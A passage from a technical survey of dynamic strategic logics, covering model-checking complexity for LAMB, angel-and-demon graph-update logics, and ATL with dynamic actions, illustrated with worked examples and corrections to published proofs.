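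where φ⁺ is φ with p ∨ α in place of p, and φ⁻ is φ with p ∧ ¬α in place of p. For example, [inside(h) := ⊤]⟨⟨courier⟩⟩F inside reduces to ⟨⟨courier⟩⟩F(inside ∨ h). If φ contains further assignments, we remove the innermost ones first. No such rewriting exists for redirections, since hybrid ATL can refer to a state by name but not to a joint action.

Names already make hybrid ATL strictly more expressive than ATL. The formula α ∧ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X α means that the current state is α and the system will still be there at the next step. It can therefore distinguish a state that leads back to itself from one that alternates with an identical-looking second state, which ATL cannot do. In their 2025 conference slides, Galimullin and colleagues describe it as an open question whether redirections alone are as expressive as all three updates together.

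### How many models one formula can create

Galimullin and colleagues state that model checking for LAMB is P-complete, as it is for ATL. The problem is P-hard because LAMB includes ATL. For the upper bound, they argue that a formula φ of length |φ| contains at most |φ| updates, so an algorithm needs to consider at most |φ| updated models. Each updated model is at most slightly larger than the one before, and the usual ATL method takes polynomial time on each.

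This count assumes that every update in the formula produces a single model, but an assignment can produce two. The value of ψ may differ from state to state, so [p(α) := ψ]φ can produce one model where p is true in α and another where it is false. A second assignment inside φ can split each of these again, so k nested assignments can produce 2ᵏ models.

A very small structure is enough to show the effect. It has one agent and two states, α and β, and the proposition q holds only in α. From either state, the agent can go to either state. Let ψ be a formula built from the propositions p₁ and p₂ with "not", "and" and "or", and consider:

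⟨⟨1⟩⟩X [p₁(α) := q] ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X [p₂(α) := q] @α ψ

1. The agent chooses the next state. If it goes to α, where q holds, the first assignment makes p₁ true in α. If it goes to β, the assignment makes p₁ false in α.
2. The empty coalition makes no choice, so the rest of the formula must hold for both possible next states. The second assignment makes p₂ true in α in one case and false in the other.
3. Finally, @α ψ tests ψ in α, where both values are stored.

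The whole formula therefore means "for some value of p₁ and every value of p₂, ψ is true". Take "p₁ and p₂ have the same value" as ψ:

| Next state | State after that | p₁ in α | p₂ in α | Same value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | α | true | true | yes |
| α | β | true | false | no |
| β | α | false | true | no |
| β | β | false | false | yes |

The two assignments produce four models. The formula is false because, whichever state the agent chooses first, one of the two possible continuations gives different values. If ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ comes first and ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ second, the formula is true because the agent can copy the first value.

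We can extend the chain to any number of propositions by adding one strategic operator and one assignment for each. Every statement of the form "for some p₁, for all p₂, for some p₃, …, ψ" then becomes a LAMB formula of proportional length, checked on the same two-state structure. Deciding whether such statements are true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem, so model checking for LAMB is PSPACE-hard. This contradicts the published theorem unless P equals PSPACE.

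In an appendix, Galimullin and colleagues add to LAMB an operator for choosing between two updates and prove that model checking for the extended logic is PSPACE-complete. Their upper bound also covers plain LAMB, which by this calculation is PSPACE-complete too. An algorithm can go through the models one after another and keep only those on the current branch in memory. The recursive procedure in the slides does this. It computes the update separately for each state where it evaluates the formula, so its answers are correct, but on the chain above it may have to go through exponentially many models.

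The extended version of the paper, dated 30 April 2025, has a new proof of one expressiveness theorem because Stéphane Demri found an error in the earlier proof. It still includes the complexity theorem. The publication list on the University of Bergen's page *Rustam Galimullin* showed no erratum or later version in August 2026.

The counting argument is sound for formulas whose only updates are redirections and new states. These change the model in the same way wherever we evaluate the formula, so each update in the formula produces one model, and model checking is P-complete. The same argument holds for the updates that grant or revoke actions in Galimullin and colleagues' *I Would If I Could*, since they apply to the whole model at once.

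Assignments are also harmless if every assigned value is a constant or begins with @, because the value is then the same in every state. The fine for the eastbound train meets this condition. Only assignments that store a fact about the current state elsewhere in the model cause difficulty. These assignments add no expressiveness, but they can make formulas much shorter. Removing one by the rewriting described earlier duplicates φ, and removing k nested ones can produce 2ᵏ copies.

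### Finding a repair

If a model fails a requirement, a designer may want an algorithm to propose a change that makes the model meet it. Given a model, a state, a formula φ and a number n, the *bounded synthesis problem* for LAMB is to find a sequence of updates π of size at most n such that [π]φ is true in that state. Galimullin and colleagues state that the problem is NP-complete.

The hardness proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of finding truth values that satisfy a propositional formula of a certain form. If the model has only one state, every proposition is false in that state, and φ contains no strategic operators, repairing the model means finding truth values that make φ true.

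The published upper bound comes from guessing the updates and checking the result, and it relies on the theorem that model checking takes polynomial time. Since a goal φ with nested assignments may be PSPACE-hard to check, the bound cannot hold for all goals unless NP equals PSPACE, but it holds for goals in ATL or hybrid ATL. The guessed updates all come before the goal, so we evaluate them one after another in the same state. Each assigned value is either true or false in that state, so we can replace it with a constant, and the check then takes polynomial time.

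A repair can satisfy the formula without doing what the designer intended. To make ⟨⟨courier⟩⟩F inside true outside, one repair adds h –(go, shut)→ i, which lets the courier in through the shut door. Another sets inside(h) := ⊤, which only relabels the hall as "inside". To exclude such repairs, a designer has to restrict which propositions and transitions the algorithm may change. For future work, Galimullin and colleagues list costs for model changes, synthesis without a bound on size, and extensions to ATL* and Strategy Logic.

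### An agenda for dynamic strategic logics

Galimullin, Gladyshev and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamic Turn in Strategy Logics*, propose a research programme built on such updates. Their running example is the *atomic swap*, a smart contract through which Anna and Brita exchange two assets without having to trust each other. The contract should satisfy this ATL* formula:

⟨⟨Anna⟩⟩G(both-deposited → F swapped)

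It means that Anna can ensure that, whenever both assets are in the contract, the swap eventually happens, whatever Brita does. Suppose an upgrade lets each of them reject the swap and get their own asset back. If φ is the formula above, the upgraded contract satisfies [add_reject]¬φ, because Brita can always reject. A designer who wants this upgrade needs a weaker requirement, for instance that Anna always ends up with one of the two assets.

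LAMB cannot yet express this example because it extends ATL rather than ATL* and has no update that adds a new action. The modeller would have to include an unused "reject" action from the start and redirect its transitions later.

Galimullin and colleagues want updates that work on many models, so that a designer can write an update once and test it on several systems. They suggest three types of change with precedents in dynamic epistemic logic. Restricting a game structure to its permitted states resembles a public announcement. Restricting its transitions, as social laws do, resembles the arrow updates that inspired dynamic coalition logic. Changing the facts in a state corresponds to substitution, which changes the truth values of propositions.

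The next step would be formulas that quantify over updates. They could express the security requirement that no possible update leads to an unsafe state, or the functional requirement that some update gives the system a desired ability. Results from epistemic logic suggest that the effects of such quantification are hard to predict. Even simple logics of public announcements become undecidable when formulas can quantify over announcements. Yet quantifying over action models, which describe more complicated events, leaves the logic decidable and adds no expressiveness to ordinary epistemic logic.

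An algorithm can also show that a suitable update exists without finding a formula that expresses it. To find out whether some announcement would achieve a goal, an algorithm can try every way of deleting states from the model. If one works, the speaker still needs a sentence that is true in exactly the states that remain. Constructing that sentence afterwards usually gives an exponentially long formula, though a shorter one may exist. LAMB avoids this difficulty because its updates refer to states by name, so an algorithm that knows which transitions and labels should change can list the updates directly. However, the resulting repair fits one model and may be meaningless in another.

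Galimullin and colleagues propose extending existing model checkers to handle updates. They name MCMAS, MCK, STV and VITAMIN, which they describe as tools for static logics. VITAMIN already covers one logic with temporary changes, the timed version of Obstruction Logic. Eirin Maria Larsson Aga's master's thesis at Bergen, *Model Checking Upgrades in Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2023), added dynamic coalition logic to STV. The user describes a smart contract upgrade as an update, and the tool changes the model before it checks the formula.

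Tools for formulas that quantify over updates will be harder to build. Galimullin and colleagues expect straightforward algorithms to need at least exponential time, though perhaps only polynomial memory. They suggest representing updates as decision diagrams, as the model checker SMCDEL does for dynamic epistemic logic. They also want tools to propose repairs, because when a model checker returns "false", the designer usually has to work out what went wrong and how to fix it.

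## Players who change the structure for good (2026)

In dynamic coalition logic and LAMB, the person writing the formula chooses the updates. Galimullin and colleagues propose quantifying over updates instead, and *On Angels and Demons*, by Catta and colleagues, does this for updates that add or delete edges of a graph. Players choose these updates during the run, in response to where a traveller has gone, and the changes last.

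In the first of three logics, Strategic Deconstruction Logic, a demon deletes edges. In the second, Strategic Construction Logic, an angel adds them. In the third, Strategic Update Logic, both act at once, as allies or as opponents. The names don't indicate which player is useful, since a demon may cut off a path to a dangerous state and an angel may open one.

### One round and its cost

The models are those of Obstruction Logic, except that each pair of states without an edge also has a cost for adding one.

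A position of the game is a pair (M, s), where M is the graph as it currently stands and s is the traveller's state. In Strategic Deconstruction Logic, a round with bound n goes as follows:

1. The demon deletes some edges of M, possibly none. They may lie anywhere in the graph and may cost at most n in total, and every state must keep at least one outgoing edge. The result is M′.
2. The traveller moves from s along an edge of M′ to a state s′.
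3. The next round starts from (M′, s′).

In Strategic Construction Logic, step 1 adds missing edges instead. In Strategic Update Logic, the demon and the angel choose at the same time, each within its own bound. Their choices cannot conflict, because the demon picks from the edges of M and the angel from the edges that M lacks. (In the simultaneous game of *Strategies in Sabotage Games*, the demon and the traveller may pick the same edge, so that game needs an extra rule, under which nothing happens.)

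The formula ⟨demon n⟩ψ means that the demon has a strategy within bound n such that ψ holds on every run the traveller can still take, and ⟨angel n⟩ψ means the same for the angel. For Strategic Update Logic, we can write ⟨demon n, angel m⟩ψ if the two are allies and ⟨demon n | angel m⟩ψ if the demon needs a strategy that works against every strategy of the angel. As in ATL, ψ contains a single temporal operator. A run is a sequence of positions, so we evaluate any formula inside ψ in the graph as it is at that point in the run. A nested operator lets a player choose a new strategy, but the edges deleted so far stay deleted.

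The bound applies to each round, not to the whole run. With bound 1, a demon can delete three edges of cost 1 in three rounds, but it can never delete an edge of cost 2, because unused budget does not carry over. In the burglar's building, the edge from the lobby to the vault costs 2, so ⟨demon 1⟩G ¬vault is false in the street, just as it is in Obstruction Logic. With bound 2, both kinds of demon can protect the vault, but the demon of Obstruction Logic incurs the cost again on every visit. A demon that deletes edges permanently incurs the cost of 2 for the edge from the lobby and 1 for the edge from the office only once.

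A strategy is a function of the position, so it depends on the current graph as well as the traveller's state. This gives the demon a kind of memory. For example, the demon can delete the lobby's edge to the vault when the burglar is first in the street, and the office's edge to the vault when the burglar returns from the lobby, because the missing edge distinguishes the two visits. The graph does not show when or in what order edges disappeared. Catta and colleagues conjecture that strategies with access to the whole history would make no more formulas true. For finite graphs, this follows from the earlier argument about reachability and safety games, with positions in place of states.

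### Controlling access to a server

The paper's main example is a computer system with four states: login, error, server and admin. A user who enters a wrong password at login goes to the error state and stays there. Other edges lead from login to the server and the admin module, and from the server to the admin module, where the user also stays. The user is the traveller, and a security engineer plays the demon.

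The engineer trusts the user with the server but not with the admin module. The formula ⟨demon 2⟩G ¬admin is true everywhere except in the admin module. The engineer has to delete two edges and can delete either one in a single round, but not both. The engineer first deletes the edge that the user could take next, so the order depends on the user's position. After two rounds, no route to the admin module is left, and the engineer doesn't need to delete anything else.

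Now suppose that an angel wants to help users who have mistyped their password. It can add an edge from error to login at a cost of 1. But ⟨angel 1⟩X ¬error is still false in the error state, because the user may stay there. The angel can only ensure that a way out exists, which takes a nested formula:

⟨angel 1⟩G(error → EX ¬error)

Here EX means "in some possible next state", which all three logics can express with bound 0. According to Catta and colleagues, the formula is true in every state, but under their definitions it is false in the error state, because "always" includes the present moment, when the angel has not yet added the edge. The formula becomes true in every state if the requirement starts one round later, as in ⟨angel 1⟩X AG(error → EX ¬error).

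An angel acting alone cannot help achieve a goal that has no nested operators, because the traveller can ignore the edges it adds and follow any run of the original graph. So if ψ mentions only basic propositions, ⟨angel n⟩ψ is true exactly when ψ already holds on every run of that graph. The angel makes a difference only for formulas about what the traveller could do later, or when a demon is also in the game.

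The next example uses the graph without the two edges to the admin module, and the user starts inside the module. The demon alone cannot get the user out, because the module's only edge leads back to itself and cannot be deleted, as every state must keep an edge. The angel alone can add an exit but cannot make the user take it. Together they succeed, so ⟨demon 2, angel 2⟩F ¬admin is true. In the first round, the angel adds an edge from admin to server while the demon waits. If the user is still in the admin module in the second round, the demon deletes the edge from the module to itself, and the user has to leave.

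The angel can also help an attacker. In the same graph, with the attacker in the error state, ⟨demon 2 | angel 2⟩G ¬admin is false. The angel adds the edge from error to login, the attacker takes it, and in the next round the angel adds an edge from login to the admin module. The demon can delete only edges that exist when it chooses, and the attacker uses the new edge before the demon chooses again. If the angel's bound is 1, that last edge exceeds it. The demon can then delete the edge from login to server in the first round, and the angel cannot restore a route, so ⟨demon 2 | angel 1⟩G ¬admin is true.

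### Closing an edge for one step or for good

For a goal without nested operators, a demon that deletes edges permanently can do at least as well as one that closes them temporarily under the same bound. The demon of Obstruction Logic, which closes edges temporarily, does not need memory, so it can close the same edges on every visit to a state. If the deleting demon removes those edges on the first visit, the traveller has the same runs left.

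With nested operators, each kind of demon can ensure things the other cannot. The table gives truth values for the burglar's building, evaluated in the street with bound 2 for every player. EF vault means some run leads to the vault, and AG ¬vault means no run does.

| Goal | Edges closed for one step | Edges deleted for good | Demon and angel as allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬vault | true | true | true |
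| F AG ¬vault | false | true | true |
| G(¬vault ∧ EF vault) | true | false | true |

The second goal requires the vault to become unreachable even if the demon then stops acting. The demon achieves this in two rounds by deleting both edges to the vault. In Obstruction Logic, the deleted edges come back, so there is always a route to the vault again by the time we evaluate AG ¬vault.

The third goal requires the demon to keep the burglar out while a route to the vault remains. A demon that deletes edges for good cannot do this, whatever its bound. A finite graph allows only finitely many deletions, so the game can reach a point after which the demon's strategy deletes nothing. If a route to the vault is left at that point, the burglar can take it, and if not, EF vault is false. An angel solves this by restoring edges. When the burglar is in the lobby, the demon deletes the lobby's edge to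 the vault and the angel restores the office's edge if it is missing. When the burglar is in the office, the demon deletes the office's edge and the angel restores the lobby's if it is missing.

The number of rounds needed for the second goal depends on where the traveller goes. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* describes a graph in which deleting two edges would separate the start from the goal. But a demon that deletes one edge per round needs at least three rounds, because the traveller moves between deletions and gets past the cut before it is complete.

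If the demon only has to keep the traveller from reaching a goal, it can often wait and delete the edge to the goal whenever the traveller gets next to it. In the turn-based sabotage game, this plan wins on any graph with at most one edge between two states, unless the traveller starts at the goal or one step away from it. In Strategic Deconstruction Logic, the plan fails at a state whose only edge leads to the goal, because the demon may not delete a state's last edge. The demon then has to steer the traveller away from that state earlier.

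### Cutting edges before the traveller arrives

Because its players can act early, Strategic Deconstruction Logic can also express an ability that no Obstruction Logic formula can. An example uses two models, each with a corridor of three states. The last state leads to four exits in one model and five in the other. In both models, every edge costs 1, p is true only at exit 1, and a traveller who has taken an exit stays there.

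The formula ⟨demon 1⟩F p is true at the start of the corridor in the first model:

1. While the traveller is in the first corridor state, the demon deletes the edge to exit 2.
2. While the traveller is in the second, it deletes the edge to exit 3.
3. When the traveller reaches the third, it deletes the edge to exit 4. Only exit 1 is left.

In the second model, the demon has the same three rounds but four wrong exits to cut off, so the formula is false.

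An Obstruction Logic formula whose bounds are all at most 2 cannot distinguish the two models. The demon can close edges only where the traveller is, and the first two corridor states have one edge each, which must stay open. In the third state the demon can close at most two edges, which leaves at least one wrong exit open in both models, and all the wrong exits are alike.

A higher bound distinguishes these two models, because ⟨†3⟩F p is true in the first and false in the second. But if we make the corridor one state longer and add an exit to each model, bound 3 is no longer enough. In general, Catta and colleagues use a corridor of n + 1 states with n + 2 or n + 3 exits for formulas with bounds up to n. Every formula has a highest bound, so none is equivalent to ⟨demon 1⟩F p on all models.

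### What each logic can express

Like Obstruction Logic, each of the new logics contains CTL as the special case where the bound is 0. Two pairs of models show that each new logic is strictly more expressive than CTL, and that the demon's and angel's logics are incomparable, meaning that each can express something the other cannot.

Each model in the first pair has two states and all four possible edges, and p is true only in the state where the traveller starts. Every edge has cost 1 in one model and cost 2 in the other. The formula ⟨demon 1⟩X p is true in the cost-1 model, where the demon can delete the edge to the other state, and false in the cost-2 model. No formula about the angel distinguishes the models, because there is no edge left to add.

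The first model in the second pair has two states that each lead only to themselves, with p true in the traveller's state and false in the other. The second model has only the traveller's state. In the first model, an angel with bound 1 can add an edge that makes the state without p reachable, so ⟨angel 1⟩X EX ¬p is true. The formula is false in the second model because it has no state without p. The demon cannot change either model, since each state has only one edge.

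| Logics compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Deconstruction and Construction | incomparable |
| Update and either of these | Update is strictly more expressive |
| Obstruction and Construction | incomparable |
| Obstruction and Deconstruction | Obstruction cannot express everything in Deconstruction; the converse is open |
| Obstruction and Update | Obstruction cannot express everything in Update; the converse is open |

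Strategic Update Logic contains the other two because we can give the player we do not need a bound of 0. Catta and colleagues conjecture that Obstruction Logic can express something that neither Strategic Deconstruction Logic nor Strategic Update Logic can, but both questions are still open. Replacing ⟨†n⟩ with ⟨demon n⟩ can change a formula's truth value, as it does with the goal G(¬vault ∧ EF vault). This does not prove the conjecture, because a quite different formula might be equivalent to the original.

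Catta and colleagues also propose imitating the demon of Obstruction Logic with an alliance, in which the demon deletes edges and the angel restores them in the next round. They argue that if ⟨†n⟩ψ is true, then so is ⟨demon n, angel n⟩ψ. This holds for goals without nested operators but can fail for others, because the angel restores the edges one round too late. Suppose a fork leads to a and to b, a leads back to the fork, and b leads only to itself. These four edges cost 1, and any other edge would cost 5. At the fork, ⟨†1⟩X(a ∧ EF b) is true because the demon closes the edge to b, and the edge is back when the traveller arrives at a. The alliance has to delete the same edge, but the edge is still missing when the traveller arrives at a, so EF b is false there.

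Strategic Update Logic would need a starred version to express the requirement that the traveller reach a goal again and again whatever happens. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* uses ATL* to express this in a game where the traveller, a demon and an angel take turns. Catta and colleagues suggest extensions that include coalitions of several angels and demons, and an angel whose edges last for only one step.

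### What it costs to check

Model checking takes polynomial time for Obstruction Logic, but it is PSPACE-complete for Strategic Deconstruction Logic and Strategic Construction Logic. The difference comes from the number of positions. In Obstruction Logic, removed edges come back after each move, so a position is just a state. Changes last in the other two logics, so a position must also include the current set of edges, and the number of such sets can be exponential in the size of the graph.

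The burglar's building has four states and seven edges. The table shows the number of positions when the bounds are high enough to allow every change. The last column gives an upper limit on how many positions a run can pass through before one repeats.

| Game on the building | Positions | Longest run without a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| edges closed for one step | 4 | 4 |
| demon deletes edges | 108 | 16 |
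| angel adds edges | 2,048 | 40 |
| both | 202,500 | 202,500 |

The street, the lobby and the office have two edges each and must each keep at least one, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible graphs. Each graph has four states, which gives 27 × 4 = 108 positions. But a single run contains at most four different graphs, because the demon can delete at most three edges in all.

The algorithm for Strategic Deconstruction Logic relies on runs being this short. In each round, it guesses the demon's deletions and tries every move of the traveller. In a graph with e edges and k states, some position must repeat after roughly e × k rounds. Since the strategy depends only on the position, the traveller can then repeat the same loop forever. At that point, the demon has failed if an "eventually" goal has not been reached, and has succeeded on this run if an "always" goal has not been violated. The algorithm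 takes a polynomial number of steps and needs only polynomial memory, because it can explore one branch at a time. The same argument works for the angel, with growing sets of edges.

To prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard, Catta and colleagues translate quantified Boolean formulas, which the hardness proof for LAMB also uses. For the formula "for all p₁ there is a p₂ such that if p₁ is true, so is p₂", the graph has a hub and four leaves, called yes₁, no₁, yes₂ and no₂. The hub leads to every leaf and to itself, and each leaf leads only back to the hub. The hub's edge to itself has cost 2, and every other edge has cost 1.

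With bound 1, the demon can delete one edge from the hub to a leaf in each round, and nothing else. The hub's edge to itself is too expensive, and the leaves have no edge to spare. Deleting the edge to no₁ makes p₁ true, and deleting the edge to yes₁ makes it false. The statement becomes this formula, evaluated at the hub:

[demon 1]X(set₁ → ⟨demon 1⟩X(set₂ ∧ (EX EX yes₁ → EX EX yes₂)))

The operator [demon 1] is short for ¬⟨demon 1⟩¬ and covers every deletion the demon could make, so it acts as "for all", while ⟨demon 1⟩ acts as "for some". The abbreviation set₁ means that exactly one of the leaves yes₁ and no₁ is still reachable in two steps, along with both yes₂ and no₂, so p₁ has a value and p₂ does not yet have one. Likewise, set₂ means that both variables have a value. These conditions exclude rounds in which the demon deletes nothing or deletes both edges for one variable. They use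 two steps because the traveller may be at the hub or at a leaf. From the hub, it can stay once and then go to a leaf, and from a leaf, it can return to the hub and then go to another leaf.

The formula is true in this case. If the first deletion makes p₁ true, the second can make p₂ true. Each further variable adds two leaves and one operator, so the translation stays short. For the angel's logic, the hub starts with no edges to the leaves, and the angel assigns values by adding edges.

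If a formula of Strategic Update Logic uses no temporal operator except "next", its length limits how many rounds matter, and model checking is again PSPACE-complete. With "until" and "release", runs can be very long because edges can both disappear and return, so the demon and the angel can take the graph through exponentially many versions before one repeats. In the building, each of the four states can have edges to any non-empty set of the four states, which gives 15⁴ = 50,625 possible graphs. With these operators, the guess-and-try algorithm needs exponentially many rounds, and Catta and colleagues conclude that model checking is in EXPSPACE.

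The EXPSPACE upper bound can be improved to EXPTIME. We can write the game out in full, with every position as a state, and apply ATL's fixed-point method with a one-step function that takes the costs into account. The written-out game is exponentially larger than the graph, and the method takes time polynomial in the size of the game, so the check takes exponential time. The only known lower bound is PSPACE-hardness, so the exact complexity lies between PSPACE and EXPTIME.

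As with the thirty doorkeepers, the complexity depends on how the input is written. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) stresses this point for strategic model checking in general. If the input listed every position in the game between the angel and the demon, the check would take polynomial time, as it does for ATL. But even for the four-state building, the list would have 202,500 entries.

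## Granting and revoking actions (2026)

Angels and demons change the edges of a graph, but many changes to real systems affect what a particular agent can do. For example, an engineer installs a new skill on a robot, or an administrator withdraws a user's permission. In *I Would If I Could*, Galimullin and colleagues describe such changes in ATL with Dynamic Actions (ATL-D). As in LAMB, the person writing the formula chooses the updates, but unlike LAMB's updates, these grant and remove actions.

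The motivating example is an elderly man, Bob, who lives with two robots, one of which fetches his medicine from a drawer. If the drawer gets stuck, opening it takes both robots, so the second robot also needs the action of opening drawers. If Bob then gets a heat-sensitive medicine, the robots should lose the action of carrying it somewhere warm.

### Enabled and disabled transitions

In a standard game structure, the transition function covers only the actions that agents have. If an update gave an agent a new action, the model would not determine where it leads. ATL-D therefore separates two parts of the model:

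- The *transition function* gives the next state for every state and every joint action, including joint actions that the agents cannot currently take.
- The *availability function* gives each agent a non-empty set of actions in each state.

A transition is enabled if each agent's part of the joint action is available to that agent, and disabled otherwise. Runs use only enabled transitions. Updates enable or disable existing transitions by changing which actions are available to agents, without changing the transition function.

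Strategies must also choose only available actions, a condition the published definition omits. Without it, a coalition could choose an action it does not have. No run follows such a strategy, so the coalition would trivially ensure any goal.

ATL-D adds three kinds of formula to ATL:

- has(a, α) is true if agent a has action α in the current state.
- [φ : α → A]⁺ψ is true if ψ holds after every agent in A has gained α in all states where φ is true.
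- [φ : α → A]⁻ψ is true if ψ holds after every agent in A has lost α in all those states.

The condition φ may be any ATL-D formula. An update can have several entries, which take effect together. If one update follows another, we evaluate the second one's conditions in the model that the first one produces.

If a removal would leave an agent without any action in some state, the agent keeps all its actions there, as under the social laws of Galimullin and Kuijer. This rule applies to all the entries of an update at once. Suppose a robot can go left or right. An update that removes both actions fails, so the robot keeps both. If one update removes "left" and a second removes "right", only the second fails, and the robot can still go right. Galimullin and colleagues mention an alternative rule that would remove some of the actions, but it would require ranking them by priority.

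Removing an action does not always undo granting it. If an agent already had the action in some of the states, granting it changes nothing there, but removing it takes away an action the agent had from the start.

### The oxygen tank

Two robots carry an oxygen tank around a circuit of three places: the salon, where they start, the balcony and Bob's room. The tank moves only if both robots go in the same direction. Going left takes it from the salon to the balcony, then to Bob's room, then back to the salon, and going right takes it the other way round. Robot 1 can go left or right, but robot 2 cannot turn and can only go left. Six of the model's twelve transitions are enabled, two in each place. Either both robots go left, or robot 1 goes right while robot 2 goes left and the tank stays where it is.

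The robots can bring the tank to Bob by going left twice, but they cannot do it in one step. If robot 2 gains the action "right", all twelve transitions are enabled, and the robots can go right from the salon straight to Bob's room. This formula is true in all three places, with ⊤ for a formula that is always true:

¬has(robot 2, right) ∧ [⊤ : right → {robot 2}]⁺⟨⟨robot 1, robot 2⟩⟩X at-Bob

The new action helps move the tank only if robot 1 goes right too, so robot 2 cannot move the tank alone. Dynamic coalition logic has no update that grants such an action, because its grants always let one agent force an outcome.

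The balcony is warm, and the tank should stay out of the heat. After the grant, the robots could still go left and cross the balcony on the way to Bob. A second update therefore removes "left" from robot 1 everywhere except in Bob's room:

[⊤ : right → {robot 2}]⁺[¬at-Bob : left → {robot 1}]⁻⟨⟨∅⟩⟩(at-Bob R ¬warm)

This is true in the salon. After the two updates, the tank cannot reach the balcony before it has been in Bob's room, whatever the robots do. The table shows what each update contributes, with all formulas evaluated in the salon.

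| Updates | Robots can reach Bob in one step | Robots can reach Bob eventually | Balcony impossible before Bob's room |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | false | true | false |
| grant "right" to robot 2 | true | true | false |
| remove "left" from robot 1 | false | false | true |
| both | true | true | true |

The removal alone is enough to keep the tank off the balcony, but only because it traps the tank in the salon. Robot 1 can then only go right there, and robot 2 can only go left.

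The order of the updates makes no difference here, but it can if a condition is about abilities. Suppose we remove "left" from robot 1 wherever the robots can ensure that the tank is on the balcony at the next step. Before the grant, they can do this from the salon and the balcony. After the grant, they can also do it from Bob's room, by going right. So robot 1 can still go left in Bob's room if the removal comes first, but it can't go left anywhere if the grant comes first.

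### What each kind of update adds

Four small models show that granting and removing actions each make ATL more expressive, and that neither can replace the other. Each model has one agent, a, and a lamp that is lit at the start.

| Model | States | Red button | Blue button | Available to a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lit | no effect | no effect | red |
| 2 | lit, dark | no effect | switches the lamp | red |
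| 3 | lit, dark | no effect | switches the lamp | red, blue |
| 4 | lit, dark | switches the lamp | no effect | red, blue |

In models 1 and 2, the lamp stays lit whatever the agent does, so every ATL formula has the same truth value at the start of both. But [⊤ : blue → {a}]⁺⟨⟨a⟩⟩X ¬lit is false in model 1, which has no dark state, and true in model 2. Removals cannot distinguish the two models because the red button is the agent's only action in every state, so every removal fails.

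Models 3 and 4 differ only in which button switches the lamp. ATL formulas do not mention actions, so they cannot distinguish these models. Revoking the blue button does distinguish them, since [⊤ : blue → {a}]⁻⟨⟨a⟩⟩X ¬lit is false in model 3, where only the button with no effect is left, and true in model 4. Granting actions does not distinguish them, because the agent already has both buttons.

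The two models in each pair also give the same truth value to every formula of the form has(a, α), so the extra expressiveness comes from the updates, not just from the ability to mention actions.

Galimullin and colleagues use almost the same models, but in their version of model 1 the blue button is available. The formula has(a, blue) then distinguishes model 1 from model 2. This formula is in the part of ATL-D without grants, so their proof does not show that removals cannot replace grants. The result is still correct, because the proof works if the blue button is unavailable in model 1. They leave a full comparison with LAMB and the other dynamic logics to future work.

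### Social laws as removals

Removals can reproduce social laws. In the version by Galimullin and Kuijer, a law allows an agent an action only where a given formula is true, so the corresponding update removes the action wherever the formula is false. Take the two trains that share a tunnel, and the law that each may move only where no crash is possible at the next step. The update is:

[¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X ¬crash : move → {east, west}]⁻

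The whole law has to be in one update. Suppose one update restricts the eastbound train and a second restricts the westbound train. When both trains are waiting, the first update stops the eastbound train from moving, so a crash is no longer possible at the next step. The second update therefore leaves the westbound train free to enter the tunnel, whereas the original law forbids both trains to move. Galimullin and Kuijer have a separate way of combining laws that corresponds to two updates in sequence.

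The older *Social laws in alternating time* (van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge, 2007) defines laws that list the states where an action is forbidden. Such a law can forbid a robot to turn round in one corridor and allow it in another, even if both corridors satisfy the same formulas. An ATL-D condition would hold in both corridors or neither. We therefore first give each state a new proposition that is true only there. Each prohibition then becomes one entry in the update. The new propositions do not affect whether the law's objective is true, because the objective does not mention them.

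The complete law for the two trains has eight prohibitions, so this method produces eight entries. Conditions that cover several states can shorten the list. For example, "east-in" is true when only the eastbound train is in the tunnel, so the entry east-in : idle → {east} replaces two of the eight. Conditions without state labels can also be reused in other models. The crash update above would work for a railway with more trains or tunnels if we added the new trains to the list of agents.

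### Why checking stays polynomial

To find the states where a formula [π]⁺χ or [π]⁻χ is true, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. For each entry of the update π, find all the states where its condition is true.
2. For each agent and state, collect the actions to add or remove, and change the availability function accordingly. Skip any removal that would leave the agent with no action.
3. Evaluate χ in the updated model.

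Strategic operators need only the usual ATL method, and has(a, α) only requires looking up the availability function.

The number of updated models stays small even if an update is inside a temporal formula. For example, this formula means that at every moment, granting "right" to robot 2 would let the robots reach Bob in one step:

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G[⊤ : right → {robot 2}]⁺⟨⟨robot 1, robot 2⟩⟩X at-Bob

A run may pass through all three states, but the algorithm needs only one updated model. An update tests its conditions in every state, so it changes the model in the same way wherever we evaluate it. The algorithm finds that the inner formula holds in all three states of the updated model, and then runs the loop for "always" in the original model.

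Each update in a formula thus produces one model, so the number of models is at most the length of the formula. This does not hold for LAMB's assignments. The updated models also have the same states and transitions as the original. Model checking for ATL-D is therefore P-complete, as it is for ATL.

The algorithm Galimullin and colleagues give is slower than this because, for every agent and every state, it recomputes the set of states where a condition holds. The repetitions multiply when a condition contains an update whose own condition contains another update, and so on. With two robots and three places, each level of nesting multiplies the number of calls by six, so ten levels lead to more than 60 million calls. Computing the set once for each condition and storing it avoids the repetition.

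The time is polynomial in the size of a model that lists both enabled and disabled transitions. With ten agents and five possible actions each, such a model has 5¹⁰ (almost ten million) transitions from every state, even if each agent currently has only one action available.

### Finding an update

ATL-D's counterpart to LAMB's bounded synthesis problem is the *bounded update existence problem*, which is to decide whether some sequence of updates of total length at most n makes a given formula true. Galimullin and colleagues show that this problem is NP-complete, whether we allow only grants, only removals or both.

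The problem is again in NP because we can guess the updates and check the result. This argument counts n itself, rather than its number of digits, towards the input size. If n were much larger, or had no limit, we would also have to prove that whenever some update works, a short one does too. Galimullin and Kuijer proved a result of this kind for social laws.

The hardness proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, in which choosing truth values becomes choosing which actions to grant. Take the formula (p₁ or p₂ or p₃) and (not p₁ or not p₃ or p₄). The model has one agent and these states:

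- One state for each of the two clauses. The agent can go on to the next clause or turn off to any of the three literals in the current one. At the last clause, it can stay.
- One state for each literal, such as "not p₁", which leads to the state for its variable.
- One state for each variable, where the agent can only wait. Two disabled actions lead from there to the states "true" and "false".

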